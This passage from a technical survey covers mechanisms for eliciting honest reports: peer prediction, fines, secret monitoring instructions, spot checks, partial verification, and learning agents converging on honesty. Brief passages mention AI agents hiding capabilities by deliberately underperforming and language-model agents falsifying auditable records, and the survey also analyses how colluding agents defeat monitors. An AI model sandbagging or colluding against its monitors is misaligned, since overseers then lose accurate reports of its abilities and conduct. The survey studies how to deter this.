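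The free-rider's extra fines came mainly in the early exchanges. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that honest agents also explore less as they learn, so the free-rider stands out less. Later reports are also based mostly on other agents' data. Suppose an agent in the earlier example takes its first 100 samples, receives the others' 900, and then skips its next 100. The variance of its $z$ is still only about 1.05.

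Honest agents also paid some fines in the experiment. They should usually have received money under the formula, so the implementation may have differed from the theory. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest returning the fines to all agents in equal shares.

In simulated problems with 25 agents, the fines clearly singled out a free-rider that followed the protocol in up to three-quarters of rounds, but did not reliably single out one that followed it in 90%. Honest agents' fines stayed low when the noise was 20% above the level the principal assumed, but at 50% above, both honest agents and free-riders paid large fines. In theory, an honest agent's expected fine is infinite if the principal underestimates the noise at all. The simulations did not show this because ten repetitions are too few to include the rare fines that dominate the average. For the same reason, the simulations cannot confirm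 the infinite expected fine that is supposed to deter free-riders.

### What the fines cannot detect

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that agents have no prior knowledge of the weights and can lie only by adding a constant to their estimates. Without the first assumption, a hospital that already knew a drug's effect from an earlier study could report it without treating anyone and pass the test. Because of the second, the proof doesn't cover lies that depend on the data, such as exaggerating good results but not bad ones.

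A cheat also exposes honest agents to fines, because the principal uses the cheat's data to judge them. If one of the ten agents takes only 50 samples, the variance of $z$ for each honest agent rises to about 1.01, and even this small increase makes their expected fines infinite too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that honesty may not be best when others lie, and that they limit only the expected fine, not what an unlucky agent pays.

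Equilibria in which all agents share the same bias also remain. An agent avoids the infinite expected fine only if its bias equals the average of the others' biases. If all ten hospitals overstate a drug's effect by 0.3, the differences between their estimates don't change, so they pay no more than honest hospitals would, but the principal's estimate is wrong by 0.3. For a single exchange, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium all agents have the same bias (possibly zero) and none free-rides. They argue that agents who share a bias do badly because they mislead one another about which actions are best. This gives the principal little protection if the agents want to mislead it, as hospitals funded by the same drug maker might.

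### Secretly telling a worker to shirk

The principal could instead pay one agent to watch another. But watching takes effort, and the principal can't verify the watcher's report either. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) introduces the problem with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check each night whether the cash in the till matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one every night. If she pays a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count the money.

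Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On the others, she pays him only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is without counting.

The same method works for monitoring a worker. The principal secretly tells the worker to shirk with probability $\varepsilon$ and to work otherwise. It pays the monitor for naming the instruction correctly, $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ if the instruction was to work and $1/\varepsilon$ if it was to shirk. A monitor that watches an obedient worker always gets the answer right and earns

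$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\cdot\frac1\varepsilon=2$$

on average. A monitor that always says "worked" earns only the first term, which is 1, and one that always says "shirked" earns only the second, also 1. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the two payments are about 1.05 and 20.

In Rahman's example, watching takes effort worth 1 to the monitor, so watching and guessing leave the monitor equally well off. Raising both payments by 10% makes watching better, since it then yields 1.2 after subtracting effort, while guessing yields 1.1.

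The monitor doesn't have to watch all the time. Suppose the principal asks it to watch a random tenth of the time, and then pays the worker 10 if the worker was told to work and the monitor confirms it. The worker can then expect 1 for working, just enough to cover an effort cost of 1. The principal can make both shirking and monitoring as rare as it likes, but the payments grow without limit as it does so. It can also avoid losing output by secretly asking the worker to do something harmless instead of shirking, such as changing the color of their socks, as Rahman suggests.

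Rahman avoids an endless chain of monitors watching monitors by considering deviations that nobody can detect. Suppose the monitor has an easier way of behaving that produces the same pattern of reports whatever the worker does. The monitor would detect shirking equally well that way, so the principal can allow it. If the monitor has finitely many options, repeating this argument eventually leads to one from which no undetectable deviation pays. Rahman's published version (2012) also characterizes exactly when such contracts can give monitors the right incentives.

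Similar tests are common in practice. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport X-ray screens, retailers hire mystery shoppers, and police departments have left wallets of marked cash near patrol officers.

The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor what the instruction was. The monitor can then name it without watching, and the worker can collect the payment without working. Rahman points out that keeping the secret is still an equilibrium, but this is weak reassurance when both would gain by sharing it. An earlier version in Obara and Rahman's *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (2006) requires a disinterested mediator whose instructions are confidential but can be verified later. Otherwise, a principal could lie about the instruction to avoid paying.

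Secret instructions also test only reports of things the principal can dictate, such as whether a cook works or shirks, and not outcomes such as how the noodles taste. To test reports of outcomes, the principal has to plant a case whose answer it knows, as Ann does with the till.

### Learning what to pay

How much the principal must pay for honest effort depends on how accurate the agents are. In Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues' *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), the principal doesn't know their accuracy at the start. It has to learn the distribution of the agents' signals from their reports, but it can trust the reports only if the payments are already right.

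Suppose two agents label pictures as cats or tigers, which are equally common. Each agent is right 90% of the time, so honest labels match 82% of the time, and looking at a picture takes effort worth 0.1. The cheapest scheme that covers this effort pays each agent 5/32 when the labels match and charges 5/32 when they don't, which gives an honest agent exactly 0.1 on average. If the agents are only 80% accurate, the same scheme gives them 0.056, and they are better off not looking. Paying and charging 1 instead works for any accuracy above about 66%, but costs the principal 0.64 per label when accuracy is 90%. The principal can run the correlated agreement mechanism knowing only which correlations are positive, but must know how large they are to minimize the cost.

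Han and colleagues' method, DRAM, learns the distribution in stages:

1. For an opening period, the principal obtains the true labels and pays agents for matching them.
2. It uses the reports to estimate how often each agent's labels match a peer's.
3. It sets payments based on peers' labels, with a safety margin large enough to keep honesty best even if the estimates are somewhat wrong.
4. It keeps these payments for a while, then re-estimates from all the reports and reduces the margin. Each period is twice as long as the last.

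In the cat and tiger example, the principal could pay 0.37 for a match and charge 0.57 for a mismatch. An honest agent would then earn 0.2 on average, twice the cost of its effort, and its average earnings would still exceed that cost if accuracy were as low as 83%.

Regret here is the money the principal pays beyond the agents' effort costs. With $N$ agents and $T$ tasks, it grows like $N\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the overpayment per task shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. Han and colleagues prove that no method that keeps agents honest with high probability can guarantee slower growth in regret.

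The opening period grows extremely slowly with the number of tasks, but it can still be long. In Han and colleagues' simulation of three agents and a million tasks, it lasted about 100,000 tasks. At the assumed price of 3 per true label, checking cost roughly 300,000, a third of the cost of compensating the agents for all their effort.

Across 1,000 runs, none of the lies or lazy strategies that Han and colleagues checked would ever have left an agent better off than honesty. But the simulated agents always told the truth, so this confirms the incentive calculation but doesn't show how agents that look for profitable lies would behave.

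The method also assumes that agents care only about the current task. Agents who also care about future tasks could deliberately make mistakes to raise their later pay. If both labelers made themselves look 80% accurate, the cheapest scheme that seemed sufficient would pay about 0.28 for each match and charge the same for each mismatch. Once they returned to honest work at 90% accuracy, they would average about 0.18 per label instead of 0.1.

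### When one agent controls what others see

So far, agents could misreport their own signals but not directly change what others saw. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It studies networks where independent owners provide services such as sensor readings, bandwidth or energy. The network may need to locate a device, called the *source*. Observers at known points send it messages and infer its distance from how long it takes to reply. The source can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it can't make itself seem closer.

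Whether the principal can recover the true location depends on *source identifiability*. Let $L_x$ be the set of signal distributions that a source with true value $x$ can pass off as truthful. The condition is

$$L_x\cap L_{x'}=\varnothing\quad\text{for all }x\ne x'.$$

If two true values allow the same distribution, the observers' reports can't distinguish them. No payment rule can then make reporting the truth strictly best in both cases, as in ordinary peer prediction.

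For example, suppose two observers are at kilometers 0 and 10 of a straight road. To pass for a source at kilometer 5, a source at kilometer 4 would have to seem 5 km from the second observer when it is 6 km away, which is impossible. But a source at kilometer 12 can pass for one at kilometer 15 by delaying its replies to both observers equally. To prevent this in two dimensions, the observers must surround every place where the source might be.

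Bandwidth is harder to recover because a source can slow its connection, so a fast source can pass for a slow one but not the reverse. The mechanism therefore deters only exaggerated claims. Milionis and colleagues compare this with judging a job candidate from references, since the candidate can misrepresent their abilities to the people writing the references.

In one mechanism, the designer asks the source for its true value and for the distribution of signals that the observers received. The designer then uses a proper scoring rule to pay the source according to how well this distribution predicts the observers' reports. The observers also forecast one another's reports, and the designer scores them with a version of the Bayesian truth serum. The observers get a bonus if they all name the same value for the source, and the source gets one if its own claim matches that value. Honesty is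 a strict equilibrium when the source is identifiable and the observers' signals meet a mild condition.

Milionis and colleagues also claim that honesty is the only equilibrium if there is any chance that one observer is unconditionally honest. The bonus seems to allow a counterexample. Suppose observer A is one of ten and expects the others to name the same false value, except that observer B might be honest. If B is honest, the ten reports won't all match, whatever A says. If B isn't, A earns the bonus only by naming the false value. A small chance that B is honest therefore gives A no reason to abandon the false value. The proof compares total payoffs in different equilibria, which doesn't show what an observer gains by changing only its own report.

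The principal cannot rely on observers who collude with the source, so the others must surround the source by themselves. If three observers form a triangle around it, one colluder is enough to defeat the mechanism. In an open network, the source's owner can register as an observer. Milionis and colleagues conclude that networks must prevent this by other means, such as restricting who can join.

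### What each design depends on

| Design | What the principal must know or control | Who could defeat it by coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Fines on estimates (Krishnamurthy and colleagues) | The noise level and the actions that an honest agent would take | All the agents, by sharing a bias |
| Secret instructions (Rahman) | The worker's instructions, hidden from the monitor | The worker and the monitor |
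| Adaptive payments (Han and colleagues) | True labels at the start, and agents whose accuracy stays stable | Two agents whose pay depends on each other's reports |
| Recovery from manipulated signals (Milionis and colleagues) | What the source can and cannot fake | The source and as few as one observer |

The designs also differ in how well they deter an agent with an outside reason to lie. In theory, an infinite expected fine outweighs any bribe, but a cap on fines removes that protection. Han and colleagues' cheapest scheme only just covers the cost of effort. A labeler who sees a cat loses 0.2 on average by calling it a tiger, so a bribe of more than 0.2 per false label makes lying profitable.

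## Checking some reports against the truth

Schemes that compare agents' reports with one another can fail if certain agents coordinate. A *spot check* compares a sampled report with the truth, at some cost to the principal, so the result doesn't depend on what other agents report. Some researchers therefore argue that checking even a few reports against the truth works better than any method that only compares reports with each other.

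Suppose a lie gains an agent $g$, the principal checks each report with probability $p$, and a liar who is caught loses $F$. The lie is worth $g-pF$ on average, so honesty requires

$$pF \ge g.$$

If a lie gains an agent 1, the principal can deter it by checking 5% of reports with a fine of 20, or 50% with a fine of 2. With a fine below 1, even checking every report does not deter the lie. A bribe raises the gain $g$, and the principal can respond by raising the checking probability $p$ or the fine $F$. Agents who agree to tell the same lie face the same $p$ and $F$ as an agent who lies alone, so coordinating doesn't help them unless they can also corrupt the checker.

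*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents that must support their proposals with records that others can audit. An agent gains $V$ if a proposal that breaks the rules goes through, and loses $L$ if an audit exposes it. Exposure also costs the agent the gain, so $F=V+L$. An honest record may take more work than a false one, and the work saved adds to the gain from lying. If $V$ and $L$ are both 1 and lying saves 0.2, the required chance of detection rises from 50% to 60%. (The paper's printed inequality has the two costs of preparing a record the wrong way round.)

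When the expected fine $pF$ equals the gain from lying $g$, the agent is indifferent and may still lie. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, allow for this by assuming that agents always settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. In one of their examples, half of all applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. A false claim to the larger payment gains 1, and the fine is 4. If the principal audits exactly a quarter of the larger claims, it nets 1.875 per applicant when everyone is honest but only 0.25 when all the indifferent applicants lie, so it must audit slightly more than a quarter. Das and colleagues also find that the best policy can leave some lies undeterred because preventing them would cost more than the lies do.

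### Checks that make mistakes

An inspector who checks a restaurant review eats a different bowl of noodles from the reviewer. In the earlier example where good and bad meals are equally common, two people have the same experience 80% of the time. The inspector's verdict therefore contradicts an honest review 20% of the time and a false one 80% of the time. If a check flags false reports with probability $d$ and honest ones with probability $f$, honesty requires

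$$p\,(d-f)\,F \ge g.$$

Here $d-f$ is 0.6, so a fine of 20 requires checking 8.3% of reports instead of 5%, and a fine of 2 requires checking 83% instead of 50%.

Honest agents also pay fines. At the lowest sufficient rate of checking, an honest agent loses $fg/(d-f)$ per report on average, or a third of what a lie would gain. This loss doesn't depend on the size of the fine. With a fine of 20, the principal wrongly fines one honest report in 60, and with a fine of 2, one in six. The principal can pay everyone a third of a point per report to offset the average loss, but an agent who is wrongly fined still loses far more than that.

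Noisy checks can even penalize honest reports more than false ones. Suppose 85% of meals are good, as in the second peer prediction example. After a reviewer has a bad meal, the inspector still has a two-thirds chance of having a good one, so an honest bad review gets flagged twice as often as a false good one. The principal can fix this by scoring reviews with the correlated agreement mechanism, using the inspector in place of the peer.

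### A shared coin can pay more than honesty

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a principal with a few inspectors would do better to use them alone than to combine them with peer prediction, even if an inspector's report serves the same function as a peer's.

Gao and colleagues' main example is students grading one another's essays. Judging an essay takes careful reading, but students can see its length, its formatting and some of its grammatical errors at a glance. The usual proofs for peer prediction assume that each agent sees only one signal about each item. Gao and colleagues show that the guarantees can fail when agents see more than one.

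Suppose two diners also see the result of the same fair coin toss for each restaurant, which has nothing to do with the food. In practice, the coin might be whether the restaurant's name has an even number of letters. If both diners report "good" for heads and "bad" for tails, their reports always match on the same restaurant and match half the time on different ones. Correlated agreement then pays each of them 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 for honest reports about the food. If only one diner switched to honest reports, that diner would earn nothing on average, because the two diners' reports would match half the time on both the same restaurant and different ones.

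Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every *universal* mechanism, one that works for any group of three or more agents without the principal knowing how their signals are correlated. Suppose a mechanism can elicit two kinds of signal, and reporting one pays every agent at least as well as reporting the other. In some settings, that signal will be the irrelevant one. The principal sees only the reports, so it can't tell these settings from those in which that signal is the useful one. So no universal mechanism can make honesty the best equilibrium for the agents in every setting.

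The result is stronger when the useful signal takes effort to observe. If an irrelevant cue produces exactly the same pattern of agreement as the useful signal, agents are paid the same for reporting either one, but reporting the cue saves effort. Every agent then prefers the equilibrium in which nobody makes the effort to observe the useful signal.

Checks against a trusted report can break this equilibrium. Gao and colleagues compare paying for unchecked reports through peer prediction with paying a flat amount whatever the agent says. Suppose tasting the food carefully takes effort worth 0.03, and the principal scores checked reports against an inspector as described above. A checked report then earns 0.3 on average if it is honest and nothing if it follows the coin.

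With flat pay, a diner prefers to taste the food if

$$0.3p - 0.03 \ge 0,\quad\text{so}\quad p \ge 10\%.$$

With correlated agreement for unchecked reports, two honest diners each earn 0.27 after effort, while two diners who both follow the coin each earn $0.5(1-p)$. Honesty is better for them only if

$$0.27 \ge 0.5(1-p),\quad\text{so}\quad p \ge 46\%.$$

Peer prediction makes the principal's task harder because the checks must outweigh what the diners earn by agreeing on the coin. With flat pay, a diner's income doesn't depend on the other diner, so honesty is best whatever the other does.

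Gao and colleagues consider cases where, without effort costs or checks, the agents would have an equilibrium in which they report based on the cue, and would all prefer it to reporting honestly. They prove that flat pay then never requires more checking than the combined scheme. They also show that all the universal mechanisms they knew of meet this condition when the cue is evenly spread over the possible answers, although some must also use a symmetric scoring rule. They had already used the flat-pay scheme for peer grading in a large class for three years, and report that it worked well.

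The comparison holds peer prediction to a demanding standard. In the example, honesty is an equilibrium under correlated agreement even without checks. The principal needs to check 46% of reports only to stop the diners from preferring the coin, and that matters only if they would find and adopt it.

Gao and colleagues also describe a design by de Alfaro and others that combines peer comparison with a small number of checks. The teacher checks the grades given by a top layer of students, then uses those grades to check the next layer, and so on down. The top layer has a reason to be honest, so the next layer does too, and honesty is the only equilibrium. A student in the second layer who followed the coin would be compared with honest graders and earn nothing. But each student must know which layer they are in, and the teacher must check enough of the top layer's work.

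### How many checks peer comparison can replace

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They rate a peer prediction mechanism by the share of tasks a principal would have to check to motivate effort equally well. The rating runs from 0, for a mechanism that works no better than random pay, to 1, for one that works as well as checking every task.

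The rating depends on how closely an agent's score tracks the quality of its work. In Xu and colleagues' simplest model, two agents compete for a prize, and effort $e$ costs $e^2$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between an agent's score and the quality of its work, getting both agents to choose effort $\xi$ requires a prize of

$$\frac{4\xi\sqrt{\pi}}{\rho},$$

unless this is too little to cover their costs. Halving the correlation doubles the prize. Checking more tasks raises the correlation, and so can a good comparison with peers.

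Xu and colleagues simulated 50 agents labeling 500 items, with five agents per item and error rates taken from a real crowdsourcing task. When the agents exerted 60% of full effort, paying for plain agreement did better than checking 60% of the tasks against the truth. The correlated agreement mechanism did slightly worse than checking 50%. Peer mechanisms did much worse at low effort, because each agent's score then depended on peers who were mostly guessing. Correlated agreement improved when each agent labeled more items, because the principal could estimate the correlations better.

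These ratings assume that agents honestly report what they see and choose only how hard to look. That explains why plain agreement is rated so highly, even though it pays diners most for always saying "good". In the simulations, agents who make no effort also guess independently rather than coordinating on a shared coin flip. A principal can use the ratings to estimate how much checking it could avoid with honest agents, but not to predict whether agents will be honest.

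Xu and colleagues also object that Gao and colleagues hold the reward for matching a trusted report fixed, although a larger reward would reduce the need for checks. In the two-diner example, making this reward ten times larger lowers the required checking from 10% to 1% with flat pay and from 46% to about 7% with correlated agreement, so flat pay still needs the least checking.

Xu and colleagues accept that shared signals that take little effort to observe remain a potentially strong objection to peer prediction. In their example, people rating language models' answers can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative more easily than whether it is true, and they may also agree more about how it sounds.

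### The fewest checks for self-reported scores

Principals often can't impose large fines, and in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) ask how much checking a principal needs in that case. In their main example, students take an exam at home and report their own scores, and the teacher can call some of them in to verify their scores. Each student has a true score $t$ between 0 and 1 and wants the highest possible grade. The teacher wants grades to equal true scores with as few checks as possible. Honest reporting must be each student's best choice whatever the others do, no honest student may get less than their true score, and no grade may fall below $-\xi$.

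Their mechanism uses a cutoff $\gamma$. Students who report $\gamma$ or less all get $\gamma$ without a check. A student who reports a higher score $\hat t$ gets that grade, but faces a check with probability

$$q(\hat t)=\frac{\hat t-\gamma}{\hat t+\xi}.$$

If the check reveals a lie, the student's grade is $-\xi$. The formula is the spot-check condition again, because lying gains at most $\hat t-\gamma$ over the guaranteed grade and a liar who is caught loses $\hat t+\xi$. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no negative grades, the teacher checks 17% of students who report 0.6 and 44% of those who report 0.9. If the lowest possible grade is −1, the teacher checks only 21% of those who report 0.9.

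No mechanism that meets the three requirements can use fewer checks without giving away more marks. Suppose $\gamma$ is the most marks a student can expect from lying. Every honest student must then get at least $\gamma$, which sets the minimum number of extra marks that weak students receive. The teacher must also check each higher report often enough to keep the expected marks from lying at or below $\gamma$, which gives the formula above.

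The total amount of checking depends on how scores are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cutoff of 0.5 with no negative grades means checking about 15% of students and overgrading by an average of 12.5 points out of 100. Meir and colleagues' own examples are less evenly spread:

| Data, with no penalty below zero | Share checked | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| US incomes, cutoff 0.6 | 30% | 0 |
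| US incomes, cutoff 0.75 | 14.6% | 0.3% of the full scale |
| SAT scores | 20% | under 5% of the grade |

In the income example, the "grade" is the share of income that a taxpayer keeps. A cutoff of 0.6 overpays nobody because no bracket in the data has a tax rate above 40%. If some agents deserved zero, the principal would have to check everyone to avoid overpaying.

If the teacher doesn't know the distribution in advance, it can set each student's cutoff from the other students' reports. With $n$ students, this adds at most $1/n$ to the average overpayment.

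Checks are harder to use when they are noisy, since an honest student may do badly on a retake. Meir and colleagues solve this with a proper scoring rule. In the simplest version, the teacher checks a student with probability equal to the reported score, gives unchecked students their report plus 1/4, and gives checked students twice their retake score minus 3/4. A student with true score $t$ who reports $\hat t$ can expect

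$$(1-\hat t)\bigl(\tfrac14+\hat t\bigr)+\hat t\bigl(2t-\tfrac34\bigr)=\tfrac14+2t\hat t-\hat t^{\,2},$$

which is highest at $\hat t=t$. But honest students may now get negative grades by bad luck. If scores are evenly spread, the teacher also has to check half the class, and overgrades by about 8 points on average.

### Verifying rewards while a bandit algorithm learns

The required number of checks also depends on how long the principal needs the reports. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who intercepts the rewards sent to a bandit algorithm and can change them at will. The attacker picks an inferior arm and replaces the rewards from all other arms with 0. An algorithm with low regret soon stops trying the other arms, so the attacker needs to alter only about $\ln T$ rewards to make regret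 grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$.

The principal can defend itself by verifying about $\ln T$ rewards over $T$ rounds. It verifies every reward until it is almost certain which arm is best, then plays that arm and ignores all further reports. Regret returns to its normal logarithmic growth, however many rewards the attacker changes. This takes roughly $\ln T/\Delta^2$ checks for each inferior arm, where $\Delta$ is the gap between its average reward and the best arm's. With two arms, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, that is about 350 checks, ignoring constant factors. Rangi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably restore logarithmic regret with substantially fewer checks.

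Spot-checking 5% of a million reports takes 50,000 checks. The principal would need that many only if it had to keep learning from reports throughout, for example because restaurants change their cooks or patients differ.

These savings require that the principal can keep checking when arms have similar average rewards. If the principal can make at most $B$ checks and the attacker can change every reward, worst-case regret with $K$ arms is at least of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$. This is because the two best arms may be too similar to tell apart with $B$ true rewards, but different enough that choosing the wrong one adds substantial regret over $T$ rounds.

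The attacker in Rangi and colleagues' model doesn't respond to fines, so their checks protect the data without deterring attacks. Such checks are useful when agents' aims are unknown. But their learner chooses the arms itself, whereas a principal that relies on self-interested agents must still persuade them to explore and be able to verify the rewards they collect.

### Evidence that agents can withhold but not forge

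Sometimes the principal doesn't have to catch a lie because the agent cannot tell it convincingly. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) introduced a model of what economists call *partial verification*, in which the claims an agent can make depend on its true type.

The revelation principle, which lets designers consider only honest agents, can fail when checks rule out some lies but not others, as an example by Green and Laffont shows. Suppose workers are novices, competent or experts, and can overstate their skill by at most one level. All of them want a license, and the principal wants to license everyone except novices. If it licenses workers who claim to be competent, novices will claim that too. If it licenses only those who claim to be experts, novices can't make that claim, but competent workers can, and they get their licenses by lying.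 The principal gets the outcome it wants, but no rule based on workers' claims alone could achieve this with everyone telling the truth.

*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) restores the revelation principle by separating what agents say from the evidence they must show. A competent worker can honestly report being competent, and the principal then asks for the evidence an expert would present, which a novice doesn't have.

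The difficulty is that novices can pass for competent workers and competent workers can pass for experts, but novices can't pass for experts. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) cites a proof that, in its setting, the revelation principle holds exactly when there are no such gaps. Otherwise, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard even with only two outcomes and agents who all want the same thing, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

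When agents can withhold evidence but not forge it, any misreport they could reach in two steps is also one they can make directly. An agent with three signed records can pass for one with only the first two, and that agent can pass for one with only the first. The agent with three records can also pass for the one with only the first. The principal can therefore use the standard theory and has fewer lies to deter.

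Tests of ability are similarly one-sided. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) study pass-fail tests that agents can always fail on purpose. If only one type of agent can pass a test, the principal can use it to reserve a prize for that type, but not for the other type, because agents who could pass would fail deliberately. Tian applies the same idea to AI agents, which can hide a capability by underperforming but can't demonstrate one they lack. Tian notes that an agent's aims and beliefs may not be verifiable at all.

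### What a principal can log or rerun

How far checking can replace trust in a learning system depends on whether an observation leaves something behind to check.

| What the agent reports | How the principal can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool it called or which arm it played | Log actions on the principal's own system | Anything the agent did elsewhere |
| Whether a program passed a test | Keep the program and rerun the test | Results that depend on timing or outside services |
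| The reward in a simulation | Replay it from the saved starting state and random numbers | Little, if the replay is exact |
| The label of a picture or the grade of an essay | Ask an expert to judge the same item | The expert's own errors |
| One meal, sale or patient's response | Try the same action again | Whether the original report was true |
| Past nausea, enjoyment or private aims | No direct check | Almost everything |

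Logging takes the least work, since the principal can record every action and reward that passes through its own system, leaving the agent no outcome to misreport. Reruns take more work, but the principal has to do them only for a sample. An exact replay makes few mistakes, so the basic condition $pF\ge g$ applies almost unchanged.

When each trial produces a new outcome, rerunning trials tests only the agent's claims about averages. Suppose an agent exaggerates an arm's average reward by 0.1, and individual rewards have a variance of 1. If the agent's estimate is based on 800 trials, the principal needs about 800 of its own before the exaggeration is twice the typical error in comparing the two averages. The principal then knows as much about the arm as the agent does and no longer needs the report.

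A similar problem arises when an agent says it searched for something and found nothing. A log can show that it ran the search, but confirming that nothing was there may take as much work as the original search. The principal can plant a few items, as Rahman's restaurant owner does with the till, and check whether the agent reports them. It cannot replay or plant past sensations and tastes, so for those it must rely on other agents' reports or on rules under which the agent gains nothing by lying.

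## Whether learning agents settle on honest reporting

In an honest equilibrium, no agent gains by lying as long as the others are honest. But agents that learn by trial and error start with a mix of behaviors and shift toward whichever have earned the most reward, so they may settle on honest reporting or on some other stable pattern.

### Why low regret is not enough

Feng and colleagues study two agents who report on a new task in every round under a version of correlated agreement. It rewards an agent when its report matches its peer's report on the same task, and penalizes it when its report matches the peer's report from the previous round. In each round, an agent can report honestly, flip its answer, say "good" regardless of what it saw, or say "bad" regardless of what it saw.

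No-regret agents do not necessarily end up honest, even though honesty is the best reply to honesty. Suppose both diners always say "good". Diner 2's current and previous reports are then the same, so any report by diner 1 matches both or neither and earns zero. Diner 1 therefore has no regret, and neither does diner 2, but the principal learns nothing from their reports.

Feng and colleagues prove that for any payment rule whose payments depend on a bounded number of recent rounds, some pair of no-regret algorithms never settles on honest reporting. In the proof, each agent ignores its real signals and draws imaginary ones with the same frequencies. It then uses a standard learning algorithm to find the best way of reporting the imaginary signals. Because the peer's reports are also unrelated to the actual meals, the agent's real signals would have been no more useful than the imaginary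 ones, so it has no regret from ignoring them.

This shows that bad pairs of algorithms exist but doesn't show that agents are likely to use them. Even so, a principal who knows only that its agents have low regret can't conclude that they are honest. Under correlated agreement, though, agents who settle on honesty do end up with no regret.

### How a small lead grows

To get further, one has to look at how the agents learn. Take the example in which good and bad meals are equally common and two diners have the same experience 80% of the time. Suppose diner 2 is honest with probability $a$, flips with probability $b$, otherwise ignores the meal, and keeps these probabilities fixed from one round to the next. Diner 1 then earns the following on average:

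$$\text{honest: } 0.3(a-b),\qquad \text{flipping: } -0.3(a-b),\qquad \text{always the same answer: } 0.$$

When $a=b$, nothing inherently favors honesty, but if diner 2 is honest slightly more than half the time, diner 1 gets a slightly higher reward from being honest than from misreporting. Diner 1 then becomes more honest, which increases diner 2's reward for honesty.

The strength of this feedback depends on the learning rule. Under a common one, *multiplicative weights*, an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is what that option would have earned in total so far. If honesty would have earned diner 2 a total of $x$, flipping would have earned $-x$. Taking the totals for constant reports as zero, diner 2 behaves as follows:

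| Diner 2's total from honesty, $x$ | Chance that diner 2 is honest | Chance that diner 2 flips | What honesty earns diner 1 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 53% | 7% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 78% | 1% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 96% | under 0.1% | 0.29 |

Both totals start at zero, and the first few payments depend on luck. If both totals reach 1, they grow to about 5 over the next 16 rounds on average, when both diners are honest 99% of the time. If both reach −1, they fall to about −5 in the same way, and both diners flip 99% of the time. If one total is positive and the other negative, one diner is mostly honest and the other mostly flips, so both lose money and their totals move toward zero until one changes sign.

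### A guarantee for some learners

Feng and colleagues prove that this process always ends with both agents honest or both flipping, under three main conditions:

- There are two possible answers, and each round's signals are a fresh draw from the same distribution. Each of the two ways of agreeing is more likely than either way of disagreeing.
- Each agent's choice probabilities depend only on the options' running totals, including what the options it didn't choose would have earned. The rule stays the same throughout, treats all options alike, and never favors an option with a lower total.
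- As one option's lead over the others grows without limit, the probability of choosing it tends to 1. Feng and colleagues call this *full exploitation*.

Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate meets these conditions. So does "follow the perturbed leader" with bounded noise, in which an agent adds random noise to each total and picks the highest.

The proof divides situations into bad, good and intermediate ones. In bad situations, the two agents have large totals pointing in opposite directions. These situations can't last, because both agents are losing money. In good situations, both agents have large totals pointing the same way, and the totals tend to keep growing. From any intermediate situation, a lucky run of signals and choices can carry both agents into a good one. Constant reports can't prevent this, because whatever "always good" earns when the peer switches to "good",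 it loses when the peer switches back, so its total stays within 1 of zero. Agents may leave a good situation, but each time they get another chance to reach one, and eventually they stay in one.

The current version of the theorem also requires the chance of choosing another option to fall quickly as the lead grows. Feng and colleagues added this condition after Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the version published in 2022. Suppose an agent lies with probability $1/x$ when honesty leads by $x$. Its lies become rarer, but it never stops lying altogether, because the lead grows only in proportion to time. Without the extra condition, the proof still shows that the probability of honesty (or of flipping) tends to 1.

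The main weakness for a principal is that joint flipping counts as success, although the principal may be unable to detect it from the reports alone. In the example where good and bad meals are equally common, it happens exactly half the time, because nothing in the payments or the learning rule favors honesty over joint flipping. Agents who lean toward honesty from the start would probably do better. If both diners began with a total of 4 in honesty's favor, they would be honest 96% of the time from the first round. The theorem doesn't cover such agents, since it requires a rule that treats all options alike.

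The theorem also gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes. In the example, the proof's lower bound on the chance of a lucky run is below $10^{-10{,}000}$, though the feedback calculation suggests that agents usually need only dozens of rounds. The theorem doesn't cover the example in which 85% of meals are good, because two bad meals (5%) are less likely than a good meal for diner 1 and a bad one for diner 2 (10%). Honesty earns only 0.055 per round there even when the peer is honest, so luck would outweigh that gain for longer. Whether any mechanism achieves the same result with more than two answers is an open question.

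The paper's simulations don't resolve these points. Feng and colleagues explain in the revised version that the code drew signals from a distribution that violates the theorem's assumptions. Their measure of convergence also counted pairs of agents as converged when both had settled on the same uninformative report.

### Populations that copy what pays

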